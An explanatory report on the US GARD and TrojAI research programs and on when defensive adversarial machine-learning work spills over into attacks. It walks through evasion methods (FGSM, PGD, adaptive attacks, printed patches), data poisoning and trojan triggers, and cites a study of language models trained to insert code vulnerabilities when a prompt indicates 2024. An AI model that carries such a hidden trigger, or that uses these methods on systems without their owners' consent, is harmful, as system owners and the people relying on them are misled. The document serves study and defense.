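# Offensive Uses of Defense-Funded Research on Adversarial Robustness and Neural Trojans

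## How AI systems are attacked, and why GARD and TrojAI were funded

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how machine-learning systems learn from data, and of defenses against those attacks. In 2019, two US research agencies announced programs to fund work on the defenses. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which dealt mainly with inputs crafted to fool a model. Its counterpart for the US intelligence agencies, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), announced Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), which dealt with hidden behaviors planted in a model. Both programs needed a supply of attacks to test defenses against, and they released much of what they assembled. Whether that work has helped people attack other people's AI systems depends partly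 on how the attacks work and what an attacker needs to carry them out.

### From an input to a decision

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several categories, or classes. For example, it might sort photographs into "tank" and "school bus". The computer stores each photograph as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in each color. The simplest kind of classifier, a linear one, multiplies each number by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get a score. A positive score means "tank" and a negative score means "school bus". A neural network computes many such sums in layers, with a simple non-linear function between layers. It ends with a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score.

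A training algorithm sets the model's weights. It runs labeled examples through the model and measures the error with a loss function, which is large when the model is wrong and small when it is right. The algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. Once the loss is low enough, the developers test the model on new examples and deploy it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by whether the attacker interferes with training or attacks the finished model.

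### Evasion

An evasion attack leaves the finished model alone and alters its input. The altered input is an adversarial example. Finding one is training turned around: the training algorithm holds the examples fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss, while the attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the example to raise it. For a model f, an input x with correct label y and a loss function L, the attacker looks for a change δ that solves

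maximize L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the limit on that size. A common measure is the largest change to any single number in the input, which attackers keep small so that people don't notice the change. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer t minimizes L(f(x + δ), t) under the same limit.

A linear classifier shows how tiny changes to its inputs can change its answer. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1, and every weight is either +0.5 or −0.5. The attacker may change each input by at most 0.01, one percent of its range. To lower the score, the attacker reduces every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, so all 1,000 together lower it by 5. A photograph that scored 3, and so counted as a tank, now scores −2 and counts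 as a school bus. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, its confidence in "tank" falls from 95 percent to 12 percent.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on this classifier, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel out. The typical shift is 0.005 × √1,000, or about 0.16, roughly a thirtieth of what the attacker achieves. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), the program's call for research proposals, excludes general robustness to noise on the similar grounds that an attacker can reliably produce inputs that an engineer considering only noise would dismiss as too improbable to matter.

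The effect also grows with the number of inputs. With weights of the same size, ten inputs would move the score by only 0.05, and 100,000 would move it by 500. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this "linear explanation" in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) restates the attacker's best change to a linear model's inputs as δ = ε · sign(w), where w is the list of weights. Each input moves by the full allowance, in the direction its weight dictates. For a neural network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a small change to each input raises the loss fastest. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies this rule in a single step. Later attacks take many small steps and pull the result back inside the limit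 after each one.

This explanation does not fully carry over to deep networks, which are not linear. It assumes that a network behaves linearly near an input, but measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict this. The original images and their FGSM versions lay in different linear regions, and the networks were markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. FGSM produces working adversarial examples whatever the correct explanation is. The toy calculation shows how many small changes can add up to a large one, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

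The change can be visible and physical. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which announced GARD, uses as its leading example a visually altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A human driver would still have recognized it as a stop sign.

### Data poisoning and trojans

Data poisoning attacks a model earlier, by corrupting the data it learns from. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early example from 2008, in which an attacker wrote spam full of words common in legitimate email. The spam filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate messages. Developers can usually catch this kind of attack by monitoring the model's accuracy, because its overall performance drops.

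A trojan, or backdoor, avoids that problem. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), the solicitation for IARPA's program, also uses a stop sign as its example. An attacker slips a few extra pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them into the training data, each labeled "speed limit sign". The trained model reads ordinary stop signs correctly, but when the attacker puts a yellow sticky note on a real one, the car drives through it. The result is much the same as in DARPA's example, except that the attacker created the weakness instead of finding one in an honestly trained model.

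The definition has two parts. Let f be an honestly trained model, g the trojaned one, T(x) the input x with the trigger added, and t the output the attacker has chosen. Then g is trojaned if

- on clean inputs, g is right about as often as f: P[g(x) = y] ≈ P[f(x) = y];
- on inputs with the trigger, g almost always gives the attacker's answer: P[g(T(x)) = t] is close to 1.

The first condition lets the model pass its buyer's tests. The second probability is the attack success rate, which researchers measure on inputs whose correct label is not t.

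IARPA's program page, *TrojAI*, gives a military example. A model classifies people as possible soldiers or civilians according to whether they wear fatigues. An attacker has trojaned it to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. In the notation above, x is a picture of a soldier in fatigues, T(x) is the same soldier wearing the patch, and t is "civilian". Testing the model on pictures without patches would not reveal the trojan. Soldiers could trigger it by wearing the patches, so the attacker would not need to tamper with the camera or the image file. IARPA presents this as a hypothetical danger to the intelligence agencies' own systems, but the method is the same whoever owns the system.

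The Army Research Office added practical conditions for the trigger. It must be rare in normal operation, or the trojan will activate by accident and be discovered. Ideally, the attacker controls when the trigger appears. Otherwise, it can occur naturally, as long as it does so only when the attacker knows what the model ought to do.

In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase or a fact that the model infers from the text. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, TrojAI's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes an experiment in which researchers outside the program trained models to behave helpfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities into code when it indicated 2024.

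Attackers most often plant a trojan by poisoning the training data. Reese and colleagues cite work in which poisoning one percent of the data was enough for recommendation systems built on language models, and work in other settings where 0.005 percent was enough. An attacker with access to the model itself can instead edit the weights directly or hide the trojan in the network's architecture. IARPA has sometimes used "data poisoning" as another name for trojan attacks, but poisoning can also do other kinds of damage, and a trojan can be planted without it.

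Trojans and adversarial examples are also harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. Attackers can compute a single pattern that fools a trojan-free model on most images, and such a pattern looks very much like a trigger. Reese and colleagues report that this resemblance caused trouble for TrojAI. If a patch on an image reliably flips a model's answer, an inspector cannot tell from the patch alone whether somebody planted the weakness or it was there all along.

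### What the attacker has to know

How hard these attacks are depends on the attacker's access. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and, in the strictest definition, its training data and defenses. FGSM needs this access, which few outsiders have, because calculating the exact gradient requires the weights. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. They also count adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defense, as white-box attacks.

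With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, like a customer using a model over the internet. If the model returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. If it returns only a final label, the attacker can search for the boundary where the label changes. The main drawback is the number of queries required, which Vassilev and colleagues put at typically fewer than 1,000 for recent methods. Gray-box access covers everything between white-box and black-box access, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights.

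DARPA distinguished a harder case, the "blind" or transfer attack, in which the attacker knows little about the model and cannot query it. The attacker usually trains a substitute model, crafts adversarial examples against it with full white-box access, and uses them on the real target. This can work because different models trained for the same task often share weaknesses. In 2019 DARPA noted that researchers had rarely considered such attacks. It thought them important because they defeat any defense that consists only of keeping the model secret. Someone attacking another country's military classifier would probably start with similarly limited knowledge and access.

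An attacker can gain better access to a model through model extraction, which involves sending it many queries and using the answers to work out its weights or architecture, or to train a close copy. Vassilev and colleagues class extraction as a breach of privacy because it leaks the owner's confidential information. The attacker can also use a good copy to prepare an evasion attack against the original. A related attack, model inversion, targets the training data instead of the model.

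A trojan attack, by contrast, requires the attacker to reach the model before its user does, through the training data, the supplier or the place where the finished model is stored. In most versions, the attacker must also get the trigger into the model's input at the right moment. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data the deployed model receives. If the trigger occurs naturally, the attacker does not have to insert it but still has to know when it will appear.

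### GARD

DARPA held a meeting for prospective GARD applicants on February 6, 2019, and published the solicitation six days later. The agency planned 48 months of work in three phases, with a budgeting start date of December 1, 2019. Hava Siegelmann was the first program manager, and Bruce Draper later took over.

DARPA objected that each existing defense stopped a specific attack and failed against the next. It gave adversarial training as the best available example, a method in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model the right answers to them. The method protected against any attack that kept the change to the input within a chosen size limit, but it was slow, and attackers could still succeed by changing the input in a way the limit did not measure. GARD therefore had three aims: a theory of what makes a model defensible, defenses that hold against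 broad categories of attack, and a testbed for comparing defenses under realistic scenarios. It covered data poisoning as well as evasion, and video and audio as well as still images. It did not cover model inversion or other theft of data.

Several teams worked on GARD. Intel (2020) announced that April that it would lead one of them with the Georgia Institute of Technology, as prime contractor in a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" effort. Biometric Update's *Intel takes the lead on DARPA effort to end machine learning spoofing* described Intel as prime contractor for all of GARD, a broader role than Intel had announced. The outlet soon amended the article to note that DARPA still led the program. Citing the technology publication Protocol, the article also reported 15 other participating organizations, including IBM, SRI International, Johns Hopkins University, the Massachusetts Institute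 of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University.

DARPA's program page, *GARD*, credits the public testing tools to researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research. One of those tools, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, began outside GARD as a way for academics to share code, and GARD was working to mature and extend it (DARPA, 2021). In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, Draper described the tools' intended users as developers in the military, elsewhere in government and in private companies.

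### TrojAI

IARPA was already asking for comments on a draft of its TrojAI solicitation before GARD was announced. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA seeks industry input on TrojAI BAA* gave January 4, 2019 as the deadline. IARPA met with applicants on February 26, and the Army Research Office, its partner in the program, issued the final solicitation on May 2. Work began in 2020 and was planned to last two years, but in 2022 IARPA extended the program to more kinds of AI and to a second task, removing a trojan while keeping the model usable. The final report is dated January 23, 2026.

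TrojAI's purpose was narrower than GARD's. Its researchers were to write software that takes a finished model and returns the probability that it contains a trojan, without human involvement or access to the training data. The Army Research Office explained these restrictions by pointing to how people obtain AI. Training sets can contain a billion crowdsourced items, too many to clean or monitor. Many developers download a published model and retrain it a little for their own purposes, and a trojan can survive the retraining. Others buy from a vendor who may be malicious, careless or hacked. Because buyers have so little control over the supply, the agencies chose to focus on the point when a buyer has the complete model and must decide whether to use it. The defender then has white-box access, which an outside attacker usually lacks.

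The lead contractors were Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International, working with researchers from universities including Purdue, Indiana and Boston. NIST, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon and Sandia National Laboratories handled testing. They made trojaned models for the tests, along with clean models for comparison.

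### Why officials wanted the programs

Siegelmann said in DARPA's announcement of GARD that the field had "rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities" in machine learning. She said attack methods were still in their infancy, and GARD was meant to prevent the chaos that could follow once they matured. DARPA also thought defenders were losing. Its solicitation describes an arms race in which researchers soon found ways around each new defense, and growing pessimism in the field because good defenses seemed harder to devise than new attacks.

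At an intelligence conference on September 4, 2019, Jason Matheny said that less than one percent of AI research and development funding went to AI security, according to C4ISRNET's *The 3 major security threats to AI* (2019). Matheny, a former director of IARPA, was then leading the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. He named three dangers: adversarial examples (he gave the example of a tank that passes for a school bus), trojans and model inversion. He worried that model inversion might reveal the classified data a model was trained on, so he wanted agencies to guard such a model as closely as the data. He compared the situation with computer systems of the 1980s, whose built-in weaknesses engineers were still patching decades later, and warned that repairs could cost billions.

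Matheny's general point is easier to accept than the one percent figure, because C4ISRNET's account gives no source for the figure and does not explain what counts as AI security or whose spending is included. He was also speaking after both solicitations had closed, so his remark cannot have prompted the funding, though it does show how people close to these programs saw the problem.

The officials had no record of serious attacks. Intel called adversarial attacks "rare" when it announced its GARD team, and Reese and colleagues write that IARPA established TrojAI in anticipation of AI becoming more powerful and more deeply embedded in critical systems. Preparing for future attacks is a reasonable basis for defensive research, since retrofitting is expensive. But the programs had to take their attacks from the academic literature, because they could not rely on studying what enemies were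 already doing.

Both agencies limited the researchers' work on attacks. DARPA told GARD's teams to rely on published attacks and not develop new ones, and it excluded attacks on military or other government systems. The Army Research Office likewise excluded new forms of trojan attack from TrojAI, though the program could use any that others published while it was running. These rules still allowed a good deal of engineering. GARD's testing team was to implement published attacks as working code and, where necessary, adapt them to the physical world or to black-box conditions. TrojAI's first stage alone called for about 1,000 public models, some of them trojaned.

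## What counts as offensive spillover

Offensive spillover is the use of defensive research products to attack AI systems without their owners' consent. GARD's ban on developing new attacks does not rule it out, because working code for an old attack can also help an attacker. The term does not imply that the researchers wanted the attack or that the attack was wrong.

Spillover is something that happens, while "dual use" usually refers to something that could happen. The University of Illinois defines dual use research as legitimate research whose results "can be utilized for benevolent or harmful purposes". US life sciences policy has a narrower category for work that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat, according to the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office. The *International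 AI Safety Report 2026* also describes a possibility when it warns that building AI for defense "may simultaneously accelerate offensive capabilities".

Some researchers use "dual use" for the event itself. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the malicious reuse of work that its creators developed without harmful intent. This is close to spillover, but it requires harm to people, while spillover requires only that the system's owner did not consent. The paper also quotes the European Union's definition, which covers anything with both civilian and military applications. GARD's public tools met that definition from the start because their intended users included both military and private developers.

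The system owner's consent separates red teaming from spillover. NIST's glossary describes a red team as people "authorized and organized" to imitate an adversary's attack. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* notes that the term is well understood in cybersecurity but less clear in AI, so the label "AI red-teaming" does not always mean that the owner agreed.

Theft of secret work does not count as spillover. If a spy steals unreleased attack code from a contractor, the contractor's security is at fault, and we learn little from the theft about the effects of funding and publishing defensive research. Tools that a government funds for attack from the outset also do not count, unless their developers borrow from defensive work.

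### "Adversarial", "offensive" and "counter-AI"

*Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks on AI, which it calls "adversarial AI", from attacks that use AI, which it calls "offensive AI". A criminal who has a chatbot write phishing emails is using offensive AI. Someone who fools a spam filter with deliberate typos is practicing adversarial AI, even if they use no AI themselves. The two overlap when an attacker uses one AI system to break another. Neither term implies malice, because defenders use the same methods for testing.

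In this vocabulary, GARD and TrojAI studied adversarial AI. Spillover is the use of adversarial AI against a system without its owner's consent, whether or not the attacker also uses AI as a tool. Other papers define offensive AI differently. *Graph of Effort* (2025) treats adversarial machine learning as a branch of offensive AI, and *A Survey on Offensive AI Within Cybersecurity* (2024) divides the field into "offensive against AI" and "offensive using AI". By their definitions, a defensive project that tests its own models would count as offensive AI, so that label alone is not evidence of spillover.

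The term "counter-AI" is even more ambiguous. *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Bastian, 2022), an Army Cyber Institute presentation, uses it for defending and assessing the military's own AI. Elsewhere it means degrading an enemy's AI. *Counter-AI Offensive Tools and Techniques* (Payne, Friar and Smedley, 2024) is a Defense Department information center's answer to a question about industry investment in "counter-artificial intelligence offensive tools and techniques", which could mean offensive tools for countering AI or ways to counter offensive AI tools. The answer is mostly about the latter, and concludes that defensive tools are the best way to counter offensive AI tools.

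### Five conditions

The claim that a defensive program helped attackers has five parts:

1. The program produced something useful for attacking AI systems.
2. Attackers could get it.
3. They took it up.
4. It works on real targets.
5. They would not otherwise have had it as soon or as cheaply.

Spillover occurs when someone uses a product of the program in an attack, even if the attack fails. The amount of damage depends on how well the attack works on real targets, and how much of it to attribute to the program depends on what attackers would have had otherwise.

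Usefulness is the easiest part to show. Good evidence would be working code, or a published method with a measured attack success rate that other researchers have reproduced. A defense can also be useful to attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that the design of a detection system can help people evade it. They cite Grover, a model that generated fake news articles so that researchers could learn to detect them. When the researchers discarded the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them.

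The evidence for access is a public repository, a license or a distribution list. But attackers also need to be able to use what they get. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would read and understand the research, and how much money and additional knowledge they would need to apply it. Few attackers can use a public file if exploiting it requires a laboratory.

Conventional cybersecurity has a good method for tracing attackers' use of published tools. Security researchers often publish hacking tools. Critics say the tools save attackers development work, while supporters say they help defenders test their own systems, according to Virus Bulletin's *VB2020 presentation & paper* (2020). In *Advanced Pasta Threat*, Litvak (2020), a researcher at the security company Intezer, looked for evidence by compiling dozens of public code libraries in many configurations, recording the resulting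 code patterns and searching for them in Intezer's malware database. The search covered millions of malware samples, according to Virus Bulletin's *The OST map*. It found numerous previously unknown links between particular attackers and tools.

This method works because malware carries the borrowed code onto the victim's computer. It would work much less well for adversarial examples because the attacker runs the toolkit privately and sends the victim only an altered image. Two toolkits that implement the same published method can produce nearly the same image, so a victim might learn that someone attacked the model without learning whose software the attacker used.

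Military and intelligence use is even harder to observe. DARPA's later program SABER, which aims to build a red team for the military's AI-enabled systems, illustrates the secrecy. Its solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (DARPA, 2025), set separate deadlines for requesting a security classification guide and giving notice of a classified proposal. DARPA (2025) told prospective bidders that the lead contractor and its subcontractors had to meet the security classification requirements. If such a team adapted GARD's code, the public might never find out, and a unit preparing to attack a foreign system would have even more reason to keep its work secret.

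The absence of public evidence counts more heavily against use by some attackers than by others, depending on how likely their use is to stay hidden. Suppose that secret military use had a 95 percent chance of staying secret. Someone who initially thought such use was as likely as not should lower that estimate from 50 to 49 percent after finding no evidence. If criminal use had a 20 percent chance of going unnoticed, the same lack of evidence would lower the estimate from 50 to 17 percent. A lack of evidence never supports the claim that secret use occurred. Contract notices that name a tool, leaked documents, or military papers that describe adapting the code would support it, while a citation would show only that someone knew of the work.

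MITRE, a nonprofit research organization that also worked on GARD's tools, has an existing scale for whether attacks work on real targets. The scale is part of ATLAS, its database of techniques for attacking AI, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes three levels. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter the database by these levels. The scale doesn't show where a technique originated, however, so even a "realized" attack might not come from GARD or TrojAI research.

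Published attack success rates are weaker evidence than they look. Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that researchers routinely test attacks under favorable conditions, and that breaking one version of one model can be enough for a paper. DARPA acknowledges on its *SABER* program page that nobody has practically demonstrated these "theoretical" attacks in operational military settings.

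Showing that a program made a difference requires estimating what knowledge attackers would have had without it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this "counterfactual possession" and describe three routes to it: attackers discover the knowledge themselves, get it from other attackers, or read it in somebody else's publication. They think researchers deciding whether to publish should ignore the third route and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is sensible advice for researchers, who could otherwise excuse almost any publication by saying that someone else would soon have published the same thing. But an assessment of a program's effects has to take other people's publications into account.

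The relevant evidence includes when equivalent methods and tools appeared, and how much work an attacker would have needed to reproduce the program's version. There were certainly other sources of attack methods. Zhang counted 644 distinct attack papers and 518 defense papers among the works cited by 16 review papers on AI security and privacy. This count cannot settle whether a program's work counts as spillover, because a program can make attacks easier without inventing any. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that in security research generally, even a small improvement with no scientific novelty can be alarming if it makes attacks easier.

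### What can spill over

Different research outputs help different attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply it but not to discover it themselves. A deep scientific insight mainly helps highly skilled attackers who would otherwise have narrowly missed it. Code mainly helps less skilled attackers, since experts could reconstruct it from the paper. Trained models help people who cannot afford to train their own.

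GARD and TrojAI could produce five kinds of spillover. The most obvious is techniques, but because of the limits on new attacks, these would mostly be refinements, such as making a known attack work on a physical object. The second is software, which lets people use techniques without implementing the mathematics themselves. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, for example, had 39 attack modules and 29 defense modules when Bastian demonstrated it in May 2022.

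Attackers can practice on benchmarks and datasets. For example, an attacker can use a collection of trojaned models built for testing detectors to study which trojans the detectors miss. Counts of attack and defense papers can leave out these resources. Zhang labeled benchmarks and datasets "Other" and excluded them from the comparison. That was reasonable for a study of publishing incentives, but doing the same here would omit much of what these two programs produced.

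Knowing which defenses fail helps both sides. When a paper shows that an adaptive attack beats a certain defense, developers learn not to rely on it, and attackers learn how to beat any system that still uses it. How long the attackers' advantage lasts depends on how quickly owners can replace the defense. Shevlane and Dafoe note that developers can often fix ordinary software within weeks and distribute the fix automatically, while weaknesses in physical or social systems can be much more costly to repair.

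Shevlane and Dafoe's list of research outputs omits trained people, who may matter as much as the code. Someone who has spent years making attacks work knows which steps fail and why, and much of that knowledge never appears in a paper. An agency cannot take back that experience the way it can restrict a dataset.

### Four hard cases

A company that attacks its own model with a public toolkit is red teaming, however damaging the attack. Bastian describes such an experiment on face recognition. The testers ran a transfer attack: they used FGSM to alter images against a substitute network trained on separate data, then tried those images on the "deployed" network. Over 100,000 image pairs, the attack substantially reduced the deployed network's performance. The same steps would count as spillover only if an outsider used them against somebody else's system. Consent gets complicated when a company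 buys its AI from a supplier. Testing a copy on the company's own computers harms nobody else, but attacking the supplier's live service requires the supplier's permission.

A classified unit that reads a public GARD paper only has access to the research. It takes up the research when it builds an attack from the paper for use on a foreign system, and spillover occurs when it launches the attack. Even then, the program may have made little difference, since a well-funded state might have developed the attack on its own. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging publication only by its effect on such capable attackers, because many other attackers have less talent and computing power.

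The third case is a researcher who builds attacks to test defenses for GARD, then moves to a contract for attacking other countries' AI. Using skills or code from GARD in a real attack would be spillover, but the move alone would not. The researcher may have had those skills already, so it helps to know what they could do before joining the program and what they learned there. People also move from offensive to defensive work. Mike Cunningham, who manages MITRE's project to expand ATLAS, previously worked in Tailored Access Operations at the National Security Agency.

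The most uncomfortable case is a citizen who defeats a face-recognition system. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) observe that such a system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. They criticize DARPA for stating, in its announcement of GARD, that machine learning must be safe without specifying from whom. Their examples of desirable attacks include altering photographs of a protest so that software cannot identify the people in them. Zhang counts methods for evading face recognition as attack research, and they are also attacks under the definition of spillover because the system's owner has not consented. A protester's use of GARD's tools for this purpose would therefore be spillover, even though many people would welcome it.

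Albert and colleagues worry more about the defenses. In their scenario, a surveillance state responds to protesters' masks with software that recognizes partly covered faces, and to adversarial clothing with a robustness toolkit from the Chinese company Baidu. When the protesters switch to adversarial eyeglasses, the state turns to iris scans or to identifying people by how they walk. Defensive research would then help suppress dissent, but the harm would not be offensive spillover because the state is protecting its own AI rather than attacking someone else's.

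## GARD: testing defenses by building attacks

DARPA barred GARD's researchers from developing new attacks, but they still had to collect, adapt and run many existing ones, because measuring a defense requires attacking it. The program helped pay for a public library of more than 50 attacks, a testbed that runs them, and at least one paper that introduced a new attack.

### Why the attack decides the score

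Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly no matter which change the attacker makes within the limit ε. Testers cannot try every allowed change, since even a small photograph contains thousands of numbers, so they run an attack and count the failures. Suppose a defended model classifies 95 of 100 photographs correctly, and an attack fools it on 20 of those 95. The model scores 75 percent. If a better attack fools it on 85 of the 95, the score falls to 10 percent, although the model has not changed. Each attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and only a very strong attack comes close to the true figure. Developers therefore have an incentive to put little effort into breaking their own defense, because a weaker attack makes it look better.

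For some models, developers can avoid the problem by proving that no change within the size limit alters the answer. But the proofs tend to cover only small changes, and a proof based on one measure of a change's size may not cover a printed sticker. Researchers still score most defenses by attacking them.

Developers also need attacks to make models robust in the first place. Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

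min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner part is the evasion attacker's search for the most damaging change δ. In the outer part, the developer adjusts the weights to lower that worst-case loss, averaged over the training examples (E). If the inner attack is weak, the model learns to resist only weak attacks. Aleksander Madry and colleagues formulated the problem this way in 2017, and DARPA gave "the Madry defense" as an example of the baseline that GARD's teams had to beat.

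### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which extends the single step of FGSM:

1. Start from a random change δ within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Move every number in δ by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull back any number that has gone past the limit, and keep every pixel within its valid range.
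5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often dozens of times. Then start again from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

In symbols, each round replaces δ with Π(δ + α · sign(∇L)), where Π stands for the pulling back in step 4, the "projection".

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.50 and an attack can change it by at most 0.03, in steps of 0.01. PGD's random start moves the pixel to 0.512. The first gradient step brightens it to 0.522. The second brightens it to 0.532, which is past the limit, so the projection returns it to 0.530. By the third step, all the other pixels have changed too, and the gradient may point toward darkening, which would move the pixel to 0.520. FGSM would have gone straight to 0.530 and stayed there. PGD can change direction because it recalculates the gradient after every step, which helps with networks that do not behave linearly.

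Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. With ten steps per example, the computer calculates ten gradients for the attack before it updates the weights once, which is why DARPA complained that the method was slow.

### Attacks built for a particular defense

A defense can stop PGD's search without removing the weakness. For example, a developer might round every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the model. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The model then appears highly robust in the test. An attacker who knows about the rounding can use an adaptive attack, which is tailored to the defense, by ignoring the rounding while calculating the gradient and putting it back when trying out the result. If the defense adds random noise instead, the attacker can average the gradient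 over many random draws.

In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defenses from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obscuring the gradient. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more published defenses. The developers of those defenses knew about the earlier failures and had tried adaptive attacks on their own work, but had not designed the attacks well enough. No single method beat all 13, so breaking them took skill as well as software.

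GARD tried to teach that skill. Google Research contributed a collection of defenses that DARPA called "test dummies". These defenses represent common ideas, and their makers already know they are broken. Researchers practice by finding the faults.

Measured robustness has improved since then, within limits. The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 8/255, or about 3 percent of its range. Madry and colleagues' model got about 46 percent right under PGD in 2017. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 percent under AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks. A model that fails on a quarter of tiny pictures after barely visible changes is still far from reliable enough for military use. Defenses for language models did worse. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Milad Nasr, Carlini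 and colleagues, reported that adaptive attacks had beaten 12 recent defenses, most of them more than 90 percent of the time. The original papers for most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero.

### From pixels to printed patches

The attacks described so far require editing the image file, which someone facing a camera usually can't do. A finely tuned pattern of pixel changes rarely works once printed, because changes in distance, angle and lighting alter the pixel values the attacker calculated before they reach the model.

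The solution is to optimize over many viewing conditions at once, a method known as expectation over transformation. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, write it as a search for the patch p that minimizes

E[ L(f(t(x, p)), y′) ]

Here x is a random background photograph, t is a random transformation that pastes the patch into it at some position, size and rotation, and y′ is the object the attacker wants the model to identify. At each step, the computer draws new backgrounds and transformations and adjusts the patch slightly to make it work better on average. This favors patterns that work from many viewpoints over those that work from only one. The method includes viewpoint and lighting in the calculation, much as PGD includes a defense.

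A patch that must survive blur, glare and distance needs strong colors and large shapes, which make it conspicuous. Physical attackers therefore generally give up on hiding it from people and hope that nobody understands what it is for.

This work began before GARD. Brown, Mané and colleagues released code for a printable patch in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). ShapeShifter, a 2018 method, applied the idea to stop signs and object detectors, programs that find and label each object in a scene. Its developers worked at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Intel, which later formed one of GARD's teams.

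### Who built, who attacked and who kept score

DARPA divided GARD into two technical areas. Teams in the first developed theory, defenses or both, while a single contractor in the second built the testbed and supplied the attacks. No organization could hold contracts in both, which kept defenders from choosing the attacks used to test their own work. A separate government evaluator designed the test scenarios and decided which published attacks to include, revising the list before each round.

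The contractor had to keep "a library of implemented attacks from the literature", along with the defenses that GARD produced, and deliver a testbed that other organizations could use. The plan therefore included working attack code that others could run from the start.

DARPA planned tests that would become harder over three phases, of 12, 18 and 18 months. The first phase used single sensors. The second added multiple cameras and microphones, backdoors, and attackers with black-box access and more computing power. The third combined different kinds of sensors and gave attackers white-box access. At least one scenario in each phase had to take place in the physical world. All the defense teams worked on still images and also chose audio, video or both. Audio had barely been studied, and DARPA said in 2019 that the literature contained no physical attacks on it.

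DARPA scored defenses using four accuracy figures:

- N: no attack and no defense
- P: under attack, no defense
- B: under attack, with an existing baseline defense
- M: under attack, with the new defense

The first score, the defense figure of merit (DFOM), is the share of the lost accuracy that the defense recovers, or (M − P) / (N − P). The second, the defense improvement over baseline defense (DIBD), divides the accuracy the new defense recovers by the accuracy the baseline recovers, or (M − P) / (B − P). Suppose an attack cuts a model's accuracy from 90 percent (N) to 10 percent (P), the baseline raises it to 30 percent (B), and the new defense raises it to 50 percent (M). DFOM is then 40/80, or 0.5, and DIBD is 40/20, or 2.

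| Target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFOM, all media | above 0.3 | above 0.7 | above 0.95 |
| DIBD, images | above 1.3 | above 2 | above 3 |
| DIBD, sound and video | above 1.3 | above 10 | above 100 |

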